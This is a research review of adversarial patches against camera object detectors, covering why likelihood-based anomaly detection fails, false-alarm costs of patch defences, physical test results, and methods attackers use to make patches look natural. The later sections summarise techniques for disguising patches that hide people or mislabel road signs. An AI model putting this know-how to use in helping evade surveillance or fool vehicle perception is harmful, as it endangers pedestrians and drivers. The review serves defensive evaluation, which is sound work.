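New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 bits per dimension. Photographs of house numbers from another dataset, SVHN, averaged only 2.389, which means the model gave them a higher likelihood even though its training data contained no house numbers. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image. Two other types of generative model also gave the house numbers a higher likelihood, and averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained flows did not help. A model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood.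 Images of a single uniform colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the result to the spread of the data. For example, the log-likelihood under a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 is a constant minus x²/2. The subtracted term averages 0.5 for data that match the curve, but only 0.125 for foreign data with the same mean and a variance of 0.25. The foreign data score higher on average because they stay closer to the centre.

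House numbers have roughly the same average colour values as CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less. For a simplified version of Glow, the researchers derived an approximate formula for how much higher house numbers should score:

difference ≈ (1/2σ²) × (12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²)

The numbers 12.3, 6.5 and 14.5 are the amounts by which CIFAR-10's variance exceeds SVHN's in the three colour channels. The α values depend on what the model learned, and σ² is the variance of the bell curve used for z. Squares cannot be negative, so the formula predicts the wrong ordering whatever the model learns. Nalisnick and colleagues call the approximation crude, but it also correctly predicted that fading images towards grey would raise their likelihood.

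A later paper, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019), attributes the failure to the difference between likely and typical. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but its probability is only about 1 in 38,000. A typical sequence contains around ten tails, and there are so many such sequences that one of them nearly always occurs. Normal images may likewise be typical without having the highest likelihood. The researchers therefore tested whether likelihoods were close to their usual values, and caught several of the foreign datasets that had previously scored too high.

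A typicality test would flag unusually plain regions as well as unusually busy ones. A large blank van might raise an alarm on a camera that mostly films crowds.

### The role of entropy

*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that models often make this mistake when the new data are simpler than the training data. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, use an equation that shows why. If P is the distribution of normal images, Q that of foreign images and M the model, then

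average log-likelihood of P − average log-likelihood of Q = D(Q‖M) − D(P‖M) + H(Q) − H(P)

D measures how badly the model fits each distribution, with 0 for a perfect fit, and H is entropy. Suppose D is 0 bits for the normal images and 5 bits for the foreign ones, while H is 10 bits for the normal images and 4 bits for the foreign ones. The result is 5 − 0 + 4 − 10 = −1, so the foreign images score higher on average, even though the model's fit to normal images cannot be improved.

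Likelihood computed from pixels would therefore share some of Jedi's weaknesses. A noise-like patch should stand out, since its high entropy lowers its likelihood. But a smooth, simple patch could score as more normal than the coat behind it, and a plain grey card might score as more normal than anything else in the picture.

Kim and Yoon's remedy is to add random noise to every image before computing its likelihood, with more noise for images that look less like the normal ones. A separate network, already trained on a large image collection, measures this resemblance by comparing each image with stored examples. The method put the likelihoods in the expected order across ten pairs of datasets. It worked about as well when the researchers gave the flow only the noise, without the image. In that version, the likelihood reflects only the amount of noise, which the separate network determines,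 so that network and its stored examples define what counts as normal.

Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* that even a newer type of generative model, a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 pixels, still assigned higher likelihoods to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. They then trained a diffusion model on the features that a pretrained network extracts from each image. With ImageNet as the normal data and features from DINOv2, the likelihood score separated ImageNet from four other datasets with an average ROC-AUC of 0.93. With features from another network, MAE, the average was only 0.64.

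The choice of features mattered far more than the probability model. A method that simply measures the distance to the nearest normal examples also reached 0.93 with DINOv2 features, and with MAE features it did slightly better than the diffusion model.

Even with good features, some foreign images are much harder to detect than others. Ding and colleagues report the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, which usually means the share of foreign images that pass as normal when 95% of normal images do. With DINOv2, this rate was 1.83% for iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs, but 63.30% for ImageNet-O, whose images are closer to the normal ones. A patch that resembles an ordinary shirt print is more like the ImageNet-O case. These tests also judge whole images, whereas a patch may fill only a small part of one, so a patch detector would have to apply the method to separate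 regions.

The problem remains open. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists several proposed corrections, including adjustments for image complexity, and criticizes them all for reducing the model's response to one or a few numbers. Its own method keeps more of that response but judges inputs in batches, so it is better suited to detecting a gradual change in a camera's surroundings than a single patch in one frame.

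### Can normal examples alone be enough?

Particular models have failed, but a better method might still be able to learn to recognise foreign content from normal examples alone. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) study this possibility mathematically in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, building on results from Fang and colleagues (2022). In their setting, an algorithm receives examples only from the normal distribution. It knows which pairs of normal and foreign distributions are possible, but not which pair it faces. It must produce a rule that separates the two distributions with an error close to the lowest possible.

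If normal and foreign inputs overlap, no rule can separate them perfectly, because the same image could be either. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that if the only restriction is that normal and foreign inputs don't overlap, no algorithm can reliably learn the separation, however many normal examples it receives. Any finite set of examples fits infinitely many possible separations. For example, images that fall between two known shirt prints might be unseen shirt prints or patches.

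Learning becomes possible if a gap of at least a known width τ separates normal inputs from foreign ones. The algorithm can then accept everything within τ of a known normal example and reject the rest. This rule never accepts a foreign input, and it wrongly rejects fewer normal inputs as examples accumulate. If the normal inputs also lie within a region of limited size, one can calculate in advance how many examples are enough. Without that limit, the algorithm still learns eventually, but no single number of examples is enough for every case.

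Even when some number of examples is guaranteed to be enough, that number can be too large to collect. Suppose that normal inputs vary in one property from 0 to 1, and that each example covers a tenth of the range. Ten well-placed examples cover the whole range, but two such properties require 100 examples, and 20 require 10²⁰. This count is simplified, but it shows why methods that compare images need features that reduce each image to a few meaningful properties.

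*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) also proves several impossibility theorems, but finds that some of their conditions may not hold in practice. Patch detection may therefore still be possible, but the theory shows that a defender needs some assumption beyond the normal examples, such as a minimum gap.

For patches, that assumption is doubtful. A patch made to resemble a floral print may be very close to real floral prints, and attackers have good reason to make it even closer. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may do well because real data and test collections have convenient properties and the samples are "average-case", but attackers look for exceptions.

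### What a factory has that a street lacks

Factory inspection comes much closer to meeting these conditions. A camera above a conveyor belt may record only one product, in one pose, under constant lighting. Normal images are then nearly identical, and a single shift can supply thousands of them. A missing screw or a deep scratch puts an image clearly outside this narrow range, and such defects are not designed to evade detection.

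The narrow setting would not fully protect the inspection system from someone who wanted to hide a fault. Its anomaly detector is often a neural network too, so an attacker could try to optimise a mark to fool it. A small normal region leaves less room for such a mark, but the network may still respond to the mark in ways its designers did not intend.

A security camera can have some of the factory's advantages. Jedi worked far better on indoor footage than on outdoor photographs. A camera at an entrance gate could have more of these advantages if it filmed one person at a time, at a fixed distance, in front of a plain wall.

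A definition of normal learned from one camera's footage applies only to the scene that camera records. Even new lamps, fresh paint or a Christmas tree in the lobby may require new clean examples. An operator with 500 cameras might have to maintain 500 definitions. If the operator pools the footage instead, the shared definition has to accept everything that is normal at any of the sites, including content that would be suspicious at most of them.

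Narrowing the setting also mainly makes the background more predictable, while a patch that hides a person is usually on the person. Even with a fixed wall and steady light, visitors' clothes vary. A warehouse could require plain uniforms, which would make almost any large print an anomaly, but a railway station cannot control what its passengers wear.

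## How well do these detectors work on real cameras, and what do false alarms cost?

A station camera films coats, posters and signs all day but may run for years without filming an adversarial patch, so its operator has to judge a defence mainly by what it does to clean images. Most experiments, however, concentrate on attacked images.

### Rare attacks and frequent alarms

SCEME's test on mislabelled stop signs shows in more detail how recall and false alarms rise together. Li and colleagues set the alarm threshold to give five false positive rates on clean regions, and recorded how many of the 1,000 attacked signs SCEME caught at each rate. The last two columns apply these rates to a hypothetical million regions, of which 10 are attacked.

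| False positive rate | Signs caught by SCEME | Signs caught with region features only | True alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 54% | 33% | about 5 | 1,000 |
| 0.5% | 67% | 52% | about 7 | 5,000 |
| 1% | 74% | 64% | about 7 | 10,000 |
| 5% | 89% | 83% | about 9 | 50,000 |
| 10% | 93% | 91% | about 9 | 100,000 |

At SCEME's strictest setting, about one alarm in 190 is a real attack. The loosest setting catches about four more of the ten attacks but adds 99,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 11,000 is real.

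In these measurements, context helps most at low false positive rates. The gates that record context add only two points to recall at a false positive rate of 10%, but 21 points at 0.1%. A working camera needs a low rate, so context contributes more there than SCEME's small advantage in ROC-AUC suggests. Feature Squeezing, the baseline that simplifies the image and looks for a changed output, caught no signs until the false positive rate reached 5%.

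The share of alarms that are real depends on both the detector and how common attacks are. *APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced the collection of photographed patches, suggests mixing its pictures with clean ones from COCO so that about 2.5% of the images contain a patch. If 2.5% of the million regions were attacked, SCEME's strictest setting would give 13,500 true alarms and 975 false ones, so more than nine in ten alarms would be real.

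The figure of ten attacks in a million is invented, because these experiments don't measure how often patches appear in front of working cameras. Wang and colleagues call patches "one of the most ubiquitous and urgent threats" to deployed vision systems, but they cite research papers there rather than reports of incidents. If the true rate is lower than ten in a million, an even larger share of alarms is false.

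A rate per region also looks smaller than the rate per image that an operator experiences. Suppose an image contains 100 clean regions and each has a 0.1% chance of raising a false alarm. If the regions are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095, or 9.5%

A camera that checks one image per second would then raise false alarms on about 8,200 images a day. Real regions are not independent, because several often cover the same object, so the false alarms would cluster. The false alarm rate per region would stay the same, but fewer images would contain a false alarm.

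Li and colleagues' counting method also slightly favours the defence. They count an attacked object as detected if any of its regions raises an alarm, but they count false positives per region. SCEME therefore has several chances to detect an attack on a sign with several regions, but the false-positive rate doesn't show how often such a sign would raise at least one alarm when clean.

### What a false alarm costs

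If guards have to check every alarm, 8,200 alarms a day would take about 137 hours of work at one minute each. Software could group alarms about the same coat, but guards who see almost nothing except false alarms may stop looking carefully and miss the rare true one.

The system can mask the suspicious region and run the object detector again without a guard's help. But a wrong mask can hide a real pedestrian, and nobody learns of the error unless the system also reports it. The harm depends on what the mask covers. Masking a poster on an empty wall does no harm if the system only looks for people, but masking a patterned coat can hide its wearer from the detector, as the attack would.

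The tradeoff is different for a self-driving car because there is no time to ask a person to check a detection. Braunegg and colleagues describe a patch on the road that makes the car mistakenly detect another car and stop or swerve. Masking the patch would prevent this, but masking a real car could cause a collision.

### Why clean-image scores reveal little

Papers on masking defences usually report how well the object detector works on clean images with the defence switched on. On the INRIA pedestrian photographs, Jing and colleagues found that PAD lowered the mAP of Faster R-CNN from 96.13% to 96.11% and that of YOLOv3 from 96.42% to 96.08%, but raised that of YOLOv5s from 95.72% to 96.17%. PAD masks regions that stand out from the rest of the image, and in these photographs it seldom masked enough of a pedestrian to affect detection.

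But INRIA is an easy test of this kind. LGS, which darkens areas where pixel values change steeply, also appears almost harmless there, scoring 96.01% with Faster R-CNN. *Segment and Complete* (2021), the paper that introduced SAC, a network trained to outline patches, reports that LGS lowered the same type of detector's mAP from 49.0% to 42.7% on COCO, whose images contain many kinds of object. On xView, a collection of aerial images, LGS lowered mAP from 27.2% to 19.1%. SAC left mAP unchanged on both collections.

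Most false alarms also have no effect on clean mAP. A defence could black out a billboard in every picture without lowering its score, provided that no labelled object was behind the mask. The INRIA test set also has only 288 images. A defence that deletes a pedestrian in 1% of images would have about a 6% chance of making no such error on the whole set, but at one image per second it would make more than 800 of them a day.

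Wang and colleagues measured wrong masks more directly for APEX, counting an image as a false positive if the wrongly marked pixels exceeded a set share of the picture: 1%, 3% or 5%. APEX's false positive rate was highest at 1% and fell sharply at 3% and 5%. They consider these false positives an acceptable tradeoff for finding more patches.

The fall shows that most of the wrong marks are small, but a small mark can still cover a pedestrian. In a 640 × 480 image, 1% is 3,072 pixels. A distant pedestrian 30 pixels wide and 90 tall fills a box of 2,700 pixels, so APEX could erase the person without this counting as a false positive at any of the three thresholds. At the 5% threshold, the same is true of a pedestrian with the same proportions who is 210 pixels tall.

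APEX's settings affect its false positives much more than its recall. When Wang and colleagues varied them, recall stayed between 92.47% and 96.73%, while the F1 score, which also penalises false positives, ranged from 0.617 to 0.826. An operator who adapts APEX to a new site will therefore mainly adjust how much clean content it marks, and needs clean footage from that site to do so.

### Printed patches in APRICOT

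Photographs of printed patches are closer to what a working camera records than images with patches pasted in digitally. The APRICOT dataset contains 1,011 such photographs, which 20 volunteers took with their phones in the summer of 2019. Braunegg and colleagues printed 60 patches, each 10 inches across, designed to make an object detector report an object that isn't there, such as an apple or a suitcase. Each volunteer photographed three of them in at least five public places, indoors and outdoors, from different distances and angles. A patch typically fills about 2% of the picture.

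Printing and photographing the patches made them less effective. Patches optimised against Faster R-CNN made it report the intended object in 50% of cases when pasted into digital images, but in only 17% of the photographs. For RetinaNet, another object detector, the rates were 39% and 3%. Part of the drop is probably due to size, because the pasted patches filled 5% to 25% of the image. Patches caused some false detection more often than they produced the intended one. In the photographs, those optimised against Faster R-CNN made it report some object in 43% of cases.

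Jing and colleagues report that PAD reduced attack success on APRICOT to 2.27%. This figure is for the development set, which has 138 photographs of only six patches, and the attacks were weak to begin with. *Segment and Complete* reports that attacks on the same set succeeded in 11 photographs (7.97%) without a defence and 3 (2.17%) with SAC. PAD's 2.27% doesn't match any whole number of photographs out of 138, but it would be 3 out of 132, so Jing and colleagues may have left out a few.

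PAD and SAC therefore seem to have failed on about three photographs each, and PAD's gain over no defence is about eight photographs. PAD achieved this without training on patches, whereas SAC's network had trained on the other 873 APRICOT photographs. The comparison of PAD's two heat maps on Faster R-CNN also depends on only a few photographs. With 132 photographs, attack success rates of 3.03% and 4.54% would mean four failures for mutual information alone and six for recompression alone.

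An attack on APRICOT counts as successful if the object detector reports the intended class with confidence above 0.30, in a box that overlaps the patch with an IoU of at least 0.10. A defence can pass this test without finding the patch. Jing and colleagues say that Jedi, the entropy-based defence, failed to locate the patches, and they attribute the lower attack success against it to resizing in its autoencoder stage. A defence can also pass while damaging the rest of the image, because APRICOT does not label the real objects. Jing and colleagues note that SAC masked many areas outside the patches.

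### Patches carried by people

To test hiding attacks, Wang and colleagues filmed volunteers with a printed 28 cm by 28 cm patch made using the method of Thys and colleagues. The table shows the range of attack success rates in a hallway across five object detectors.

| Defence | At 1 m | At 3 m |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.67–29.71% | 19.29–23.38% |
| LGS | 15.27–19.67% | 11.39–16.34% |
| SAC | 23.67–29.71% | 19.29–23.38% |
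| PAD | 6.54–16.09% | 8.33–11.22% |
| Jedi | 2.33–4.71% | 0.94–2.08% |
| APEX | 2.25–3.74% | 0.96–1.86% |

Even with no defence, the attack failed in more than 70% of cases. APEX and Jedi stopped most of the rest. This is a good result for Jedi, which did much worse than PAD against this type of patch in the same researchers' digital tests. Jedi looks for high entropy, so a plain hallway suits it.

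PAD's result shows how false alarms can help an attacker. Wang and colleagues attribute its higher rates to its tendency to mask parts of the body. If the mask covers so much of a person that the object detector misses them, the attack succeeds even if the patch itself had no effect. The test measures this harm only for people who carry a patch, not for other passers-by.

Jing and colleagues found the opposite in their own physical test, where PAD protected YOLOv8n better than Jedi did. They printed nine patches, held them in front of the camera in five indoor and outdoor scenes, and tested the defences on 1,100 images taken from the videos. The patches may explain the disagreement, since six of the nine looked natural, while Wang and colleagues used a single noise-like design. Jing and colleagues had also selected images in which the attacks worked relatively well, which makes defences easier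 to compare but exaggerates how dangerous the patches are in ordinary footage.

SAC had no measurable effect in either test of patches carried by people. Jing and colleagues explain that the version they used had been trained on digital noise. SAC did well on APRICOT after training on photographs of printed patches, which suggests that a trained detector needs such photographs in its training data.

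Wang and colleagues also tested APEX under four levels of light, with YOLOv3 at a distance of 3 m:

| Place | Light level | Attack success with APEX |
|---|---|---|
| Hallway | 200 lux | 1.86% |
| Laboratory | 500 lux | 1.97% |
| Balcony | 1,000 lux | 3.98% |
| Outdoors | 10,000 lux | 3.21% |

APEX kept attack success low in all four places, but only the hallway has a published success rate without a defence, 23.38%. In the other three, the light may also have weakened the patch, so the low rates may not be due to APEX alone. The backgrounds changed with the light, so either could explain the small differences between places. The test also has far less variety than the same number of unrelated images would, because only two people wore patches and the researchers took 20 frames from each second of video, which makes neighbouring frames nearly identical.

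### How the camera removes evidence

PAD's recompression map can expose a pasted patch because the patch and the photograph have different compression histories. When a camera photographs a patch printed on cardboard, the patch and the coat behind it pass through the same lens, sensor and compression, so re-saving the picture no longer reveals a different history. For example, if compression rounds the strength of some pattern of light and dark to multiples of 10, it does so on both the cardboard and the coat. The two regions may still react differently to re-saving, but mostly because one has a finer texture than the other.

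Jing and colleagues expect this weakening and suggest giving the mutual information map more weight for printed patches. They used equal weights in all their tests, so the benefit of changing them is untested. Surveillance video could cause a further problem, because many video encoders compress some parts of a frame more than others, which would create differences in quality even in clean footage.

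Filming a patch with a real camera can weaken both the attack and the evidence used to detect it. Blur and uneven light remove fine detail that a patch may depend on, so an attacker has to use patterns that survive them. Braunegg and colleagues describe a trade-off in which more robust patches tend to be more conspicuous. This helps texture-based detectors, but only while the attacker has no reason to disguise the pattern.

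### Viewpoint, distance and scene

A patch attached to an object stays the same, but the camera's view of it changes. *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) measures how much this affects the attack. Their system builds a 3D model of a real scene from photographs, attaches a patch to an object's surface in the model, and renders the scene from new positions. They call the set of views in which the attack works the attack's operational envelope.

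To check the system, the researchers attached printed patches to seven objects, including a stop sign, a laptop and a book, and took about 305 photographs of each scene. They then rendered each model from the same camera positions. The patches were meant to make an image classifier assign a chosen label. For comparison, they also used a common shortcut, warping a flat picture of the patch and pasting it into the image.

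| Distance | Viewing angle | Success of printed patch | Predicted by AdvScene | Predicted by flat pasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | under 15° | 62.57% | 58.55% | 50.02% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.22% | 31.71% | 57.66% |
| Under 1 m | over 45° | 0.19% | 0.00% | 59.85% |
| 1–3 m | under 15° | 60.71% | 63.74% | 44.47% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 48.96% | 53.40% | 47.19% |
| 1–3 m | over 45° | 66.89% | 61.63% | 55.60% |
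| Over 3 m | under 15° | 24.70% | 42.17% | 13.89% |
| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.24% | 34.79% | 8.33% |
| All views | all angles | 45.26% | 45.96% | 51.72% |

The printed patches almost never worked when seen up close and at a steep angle, although pasting them flat into images predicted success more than half the time. Much of the evidence about defences comes from similarly pasted patches, so it includes views in which a real patch might be harmless.

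Distance and angle do not fully explain how well the patches worked. Between 1 and 3 m, the patches worked best at steep angles, the reverse of the result up close. The groups may contain different mixtures of the seven objects, and Yuan and Zhang do not separate the results by object.

The researchers describe the agreement between AdvScene and the printed patches as 99.30% because the overall success rates differ by 0.70 percentage points. The errors behind that average are larger and go in both directions. Beyond 3 m, AdvScene overestimated success by about 15 to 17 points, so the researchers base their main conclusions on shorter distances.

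They then rendered 59 single-object scenes and 28 driving scenes with traffic signs, each from 2,457 views. Attacks usually worked best near the view the researchers had optimised them for, and weakened as the camera moved away from it. Rotating the camera around its line of sight mattered much less because it hardly changes the patch's visible size or shape. Larger patches worked more often but still failed at some distances and angles.

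In the driving scenes, the effect of moving the camera depended on the direction. A car passes a roadside sign on one side, so moving the camera one way may give a better view of the sign, while moving it the other way makes the sign look narrower or pushes it towards the edge of the picture. The object detectors YOLOv8 and RT-DETR also failed in different views of the same patch.

These results suggest that a useful test of a defence would separate the views in which a patch works from those in which it doesn't. Missing a patch at an angle where it has no effect does little harm, but missing it in the few views where it works could be dangerous, and a single localisation recall averages over both. Yuan and Zhang measured attacks rather than patch detectors, so it is still unknown how much the views that defeat a defence overlap with the views in which a patch works. They also didn't test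 changing light, weather or motion blur, all of which a car's camera encounters.

### Video and running time

Jing et al. and Wang et al. both filmed their patches but tested the defences on individual images. A camera system could also compare an alarm with earlier frames. If each clean frame had an independent 9.5% chance of raising a false alarm, five in a row would occur in about one in 128,000 five-frame sequences. But a striped coat that causes a false alarm in one frame will probably still be there in the next, so requiring five alarms in a row would filter out only brief errors. It would also delay true alarms and could miss a patch that is recognisable only for a moment.

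Following a scene through time also requires a defence that is fast enough. Wang and colleagues timed the defences with five object detectors and three image collections, using one NVIDIA A6000, a professional graphics processor (GPU):

| Defence | Seconds per image |
|---|---|
| LGS | 0.03–0.11 |
| SAC | 0.09–0.28 |
| Jedi | 1.98–3.35 |
| PAD | 4.21–6.14 |
| APEX, finding the patch only | 3.62–5.98 |
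| APEX, finding and repainting it | 6.94–9.21 |

Only LGS and SAC come near the speed of live video, and they were the two weakest defences in the hallway. A car at 50 km/h travels almost 100 metres in the seven seconds APEX takes at its fastest, so APEX is too slow for driving, as are PAD and Jedi. At an entrance, a person could walk past the camera before APEX had finished processing the first image. Sending an alert without repainting the image would save about three seconds, which might be enough if a guard can still stop the visitor further inside.

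Wang and colleagues used eight GPUs to reduce the average time for one combination from 7.39 to 1.21 seconds per image. They processed separate images in parallel, which increases throughput but would not shorten the wait for any one image. APEX is better suited to checking recordings afterwards, but at 7.39 seconds per image, one GPU would still need more than a week to check a day of footage sampled once per second.

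## How do attackers make a patch look as if it belongs?

Software that measures texture can detect a garish patch, and people nearby can notice it. Many attacks therefore constrain the pattern, and papers describe the result as natural, inconspicuous or stealthy. These words can refer to any of three aims: making the patch look harmless to a person, matching it to the pixels around it, or making it a plausible thing to find in that scene.

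### One aim does not bring the others

A photograph of a dog printed on a grey coat looks harmless, and it is plausible because people wear such prints. But it does not match the coat, because the plain fabric ends abruptly where the dog begins. On a stop sign, the same print would still look harmless but would be implausible. A patch that continues the sign's red paint would match the surrounding pixels, but someone who looked closely might see a smear that does not belong there.

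*The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) lists QR-code patches among the attempts to make patches less suspicious. Few people would question a QR code on a poster or a shop door, but its black and white squares contrast sharply with almost anything behind them.

A natural appearance doesn't guarantee ordinary pixel statistics either. Zheng and colleagues saw little difference in fine detail between natural-looking and noise-like patches, although earlier research had suggested that the fine detail in natural-looking patches closely resembles that of their surroundings. People probably recognise a dog in a patch by its overall shape and overlook how the optimisation has changed its fur.

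How plausible a patch looks depends heavily on where it is, so a method that controls only the pattern leaves much of the plausibility up to whoever places the patch. A dog print, for example, becomes plausible when somebody wears it on a T-shirt. Choosing a false label that suits the scene changes the detector's output but not how the patch looks.

### Trading strength for appearance

Most of these methods share a principle that fits in one line. They search for the pattern with the lowest value of

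total = S + λ × U

For a hiding attack, S is the detector's score for the person, averaged over many pictures, so a low S means a strong attack. U measures how unnatural the pattern looks, and λ is the weight given to U.

Suppose a garish pattern has S = 0.10 and U = 0.9, while a floral one has S = 0.30 and U = 0.2. With λ = 0.1, the totals are 0.19 and 0.32, so the search selects the garish pattern. With λ = 0.5, the totals are 0.55 and 0.40, so it selects the floral one.

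The floral pattern is the weaker attack, but both patterns hide the person in an average picture if the detector reports people only above a score of 0.5. The difference matters in harder views, where distance or glare weakens the patch, because the floral pattern leaves the person's score closer to 0.5. An experiment with easy views can therefore fail to show that the natural-looking patch is weaker.

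A method can also restrict its search to an approved kind of pattern instead of using a penalty. Tightening this restriction has much the same effect as raising λ.

The two terms conflict partly because a patch is small. Lin, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion to Confusion*, point out that an attack confined to a small area needs large changes to the pixels there, and these usually form a conspicuous pattern. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) adds that many successful attacks on object recognition concentrate on edges and textures.

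*MVPatch* (2023) measures the trade-off between naturalness and attack strength by changing the weight on naturalness within a single method. Increasing the weight from its lowest to its highest value raised the patch's naturalness score from 35.59 to 81.01 and weakened the attack.

### Images that a generator can produce

In *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*, Hu, Kung and colleagues (2021) use a generative adversarial network (GAN) to restrict the search for a patch. A GAN consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator makes images, and the second network is trained to tell them from real ones. The finished generator turns a list of numbers into a picture, such as one of a dog. The attack changes these numbers rather than the patch's pixels, so every candidate is a picture that the generator can make.

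A generator makes its most realistic pictures from lists of numbers like those it received in training, and the pictures get stranger as the lists get further from those. Hu and colleagues limit how far the search can go, and they say this limit controls the trade-off between realism and attack strength.

The generator's range also limits the attacker. Guesmi, Ding and colleagues (2023) argue in *DAP* that it is too narrow to make a patch effective, inconspicuous and robust to real-world changes of view all at once. A dog patch on a shirt may fool the detector from the front but fail when the shirt creases, and the generator may be unable to produce a similar dog that works in both cases.

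*Patch of Invisibility* (2023) presents a version of this attack that also searches a GAN's images but needs no access to the object detector's internal calculations, so keeping those secret does not rule it out.

Lin and colleagues replace the GAN with a diffusion model that generates images from a written description. The attack starts with one such image, then repeatedly adds some noise, has the model remove it using the same description, and adjusts the image to lower the detector's score for the person. Reusing the description helps keep the subject recognisable. Lin and colleagues report more varied and natural patches than earlier methods produced, with attack performance they call "acceptable".

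Attackers can also make a patch look as if it belongs without using a generator. Tan, Ji and colleagues (2021) made patches with cartoon-like patterns, which they call legitimate adversarial patches. According to Lin and colleagues, the method scores how reasonable a patch's colours, edges and texture look, and uses that score to keep the disturbance from becoming obvious. This comes closest to the formula above, with U built from visible properties instead of a learned model of photographs.

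Hu et al. and Lin et al. both present their work partly as a way to protect people's privacy from cameras. Someone wearing a patch for privacy has good reason to want a socially acceptable pattern.

### Patterns taken from the target itself

Attackers can also make a patch resemble the image it will cover. Bai, Luo and Zhao (2021), in *Inconspicuous Adversarial Patches for Fooling Image Recognition Systems on Mobile Devices*, train a series of small generators on one image, working from coarse shapes to fine detail. At each stage, a second network compares the patched image with the original, so the generator learns to continue the surrounding colours and textures. They place the patch on the part of the image that most influences the classifier.

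Bai and colleagues' patches covered less than 2% of the image and fooled the classifier Inception V3 in 99.58% of cases, compared with 56.94% for patches made by the method of Brown and colleagues and 48.33% for LaVAN. Blending in did not appear to make the patches less effective, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of appearance, because Bai and colleagues fitted each patch to one image and one position, whereas the method of Brown and colleagues makes a patch for use in many scenes. The test also used only 100 photographs from ten classes.

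In a physical test, they printed patches for five road signs and took 75 photographs with the patches and 75 without. The classifier recognised the sign in 67 of the clean photographs and 34 of the patched ones. The attack therefore still worked when printed, but less reliably than the digital figure suggests.

A patch made to match one sign stops matching when somebody moves it to another. The background behind a walking pedestrian changes constantly, so the only stable surface to match is the pedestrian's own clothing. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) mentions other methods that gradually evolve a patch to match nearby textures. The same limit should apply to them.

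Relighting, a smaller correction, adjusts the brightness and colour of a digitally pasted patch to match the light in the photograph. *REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2023) simulates lighting, along with the patch's position and angle on a road sign, to make tests more realistic rather than to disguise the patch. Relighting leaves the pattern as odd as before and removes only a lighting mismatch found mainly in pasted images, since a printed patch is already lit by the scene. Wang and colleagues show examples in which APEX still located relit patches.

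### Ordinary patterns in suitable places

Other attacks rely on what people expect to see on a particular surface. According to *The Outline of Deception*, PS-GAN, a method by Liu and colleagues (2019), makes patches that resemble the graffiti often found on road signs. A passer-by who notices such a patch can take it for ordinary vandalism.

*The Outline of Deception* also describes attacks that use real stickers and search only for an effective position and angle. These are the hardest case for any definition of normal based on the pattern, because the stickers themselves are ordinary. Only their placement could be abnormal, and people put stickers on things at all sorts of angles.

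Attackers can also cover a whole garment with a repeating pattern, so that some of it faces the camera whichever way the wearer turns. A single printed square fails when the wearer turns it out of the camera's view. Zheng and colleagues describe *Adversarial Texture*, which uses an expandable generator to make a texture that deceives detectors from many angles.

Patterned clothes are common, so the texture is plausible on a person even if it resembles no natural object. Wang and colleagues class one such attack, TC-EGA, as non-naturalistic. That is accurate for the pattern, but on a crowded street a loud abstract shirt may attract less attention than a realistic picture of a dog on a lamp post.

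### What people notice

Bai and colleagues ran two online surveys on how conspicuous different patches were. In the first, which produced 102 answer sheets, participants looked at a set of 20 images and marked those in which they noticed a synthetic patch. In the second, which produced 103, participants saw four versions of an image and graded how natural each looked, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

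| Version of the image | Marked as containing a patch | Average grade |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 12.15% | 3.548 |
| Patch by the method of Brown and colleagues | 93.63% | 1.554 |
| PS-GAN patch | 89.90% | 1.912 |
| Patch derived from the image | 36.96% | 3.078 |

People marked 12.15% of untouched images, so some of the 36.96% must also be guesses. If people who didn't notice a patch marked the image at that same rate, then people noticed about 28% of the blended patches.

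PS-GAN's patches imitate graffiti, yet participants marked them almost as often as patches with no disguise, so the imitation did little to make them look as if they belonged in the pictures. This may be partly because of the images used. The attack tests used classes such as Persian cats and hourglasses, and if the survey used the same classes, graffiti would have been out of place in most of the pictures.

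These participants were also looking for patches, unlike passers-by. Noticing a patch is also different from suspecting it. People would notice a large dog on a T-shirt, but the disguise works if nobody thinks it odd. To measure suspicion, a survey would have to show people street photographs without mentioning patches and ask whether anything seemed suspicious.

Hu and colleagues also ran several surveys and report that people found their patches significantly more natural than earlier ones, though this is easy to achieve when the earlier patches are garish. *MVPatch* looked for the point at which extra naturalness stops being visible. Feedback from 20 participants suggested that patches with a naturalness score above 75 generally looked more natural, and that higher scores added little. Raising the score further therefore weakens the attack for little visible gain.

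### What naturalness costs the attacker

In principle, restricting the search to natural-looking patterns cannot improve the strongest possible patch, because an unrestricted search could choose any of those patterns too. But real searches do not find the best pattern. An unrestricted search might settle on one that works only against the detector used to make it, while a restricted search might avoid this. A natural-looking patch can therefore beat a noise-like one in practice, but such a result needs an explanation.

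Hu and colleagues compared natural-looking and unconstrained patches under the same conditions on the INRIA pedestrian photographs. The table gives each detector's mAP, on a scale where the clean images score 100%. The natural-looking patch in each row was optimised for that row's detector. The unconstrained patch is the same in every row and was made with Thys and colleagues' method, using a YOLO detector.

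| Detector tested | Natural-looking patch | Unconstrained patch | Plain grey patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 12.06% | 2.13% | 72.66% |
| YOLOv3 | 34.93% | 22.51% | 74.17% |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 10.02% | 8.74% | 67.52% |
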